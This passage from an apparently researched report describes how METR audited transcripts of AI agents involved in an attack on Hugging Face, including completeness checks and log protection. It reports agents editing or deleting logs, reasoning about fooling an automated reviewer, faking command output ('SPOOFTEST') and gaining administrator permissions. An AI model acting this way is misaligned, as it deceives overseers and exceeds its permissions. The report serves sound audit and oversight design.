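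Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors and make the auditor less dependent on the company under audit. METR relied on OpenAI for the model, free credits and permission to run it fast enough to get through the transcripts. OpenAI also had to switch off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. Another company's filters could cause the same problem, and OpenAI might not want its transcripts to go to a competitor. An auditor could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the developer's computers. Even if this model were less capable, it could recheck a sample of the records, and a person could read those on which the two models disagreed.

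An AI reader cannot find a problem in a record it never receives. To test whether their first 285 or so transcripts were complete, METR's researchers randomly sampled messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent look for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, the analysis agent matched only three to a transcript. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and matched six, so the analysis agent had missed half of the possible matches. But the transcripts for most of the 15 messages really were missing, and OpenAI then provided a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and the probable author of six more.

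The audited system should also have no access to the original logs. The agents in the attack wrongly expected an AI system to read their transcripts and check whether they had followed the rules of the test. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling this automated reader rather than people. Many edited or deleted the log files they could access. This did not affect the transcripts METR used, because a separate system had recorded them.

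Protecting the logs did not stop agents from faking the results of commands before the log recorded them. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST", and the log accurately recorded the false result. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but a more careful fake would have been harder to find. An auditor would need a second record from another source, such as network traffic, to detect one, much as a financial auditor compares a company's ledger with the bank's records.

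The message board was less well protected. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it, and OpenAI copied the messages for the investigation a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in important ways, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had also saved each message as it arrived, on a system the agents could not reach, the researchers could have compared the two copies.
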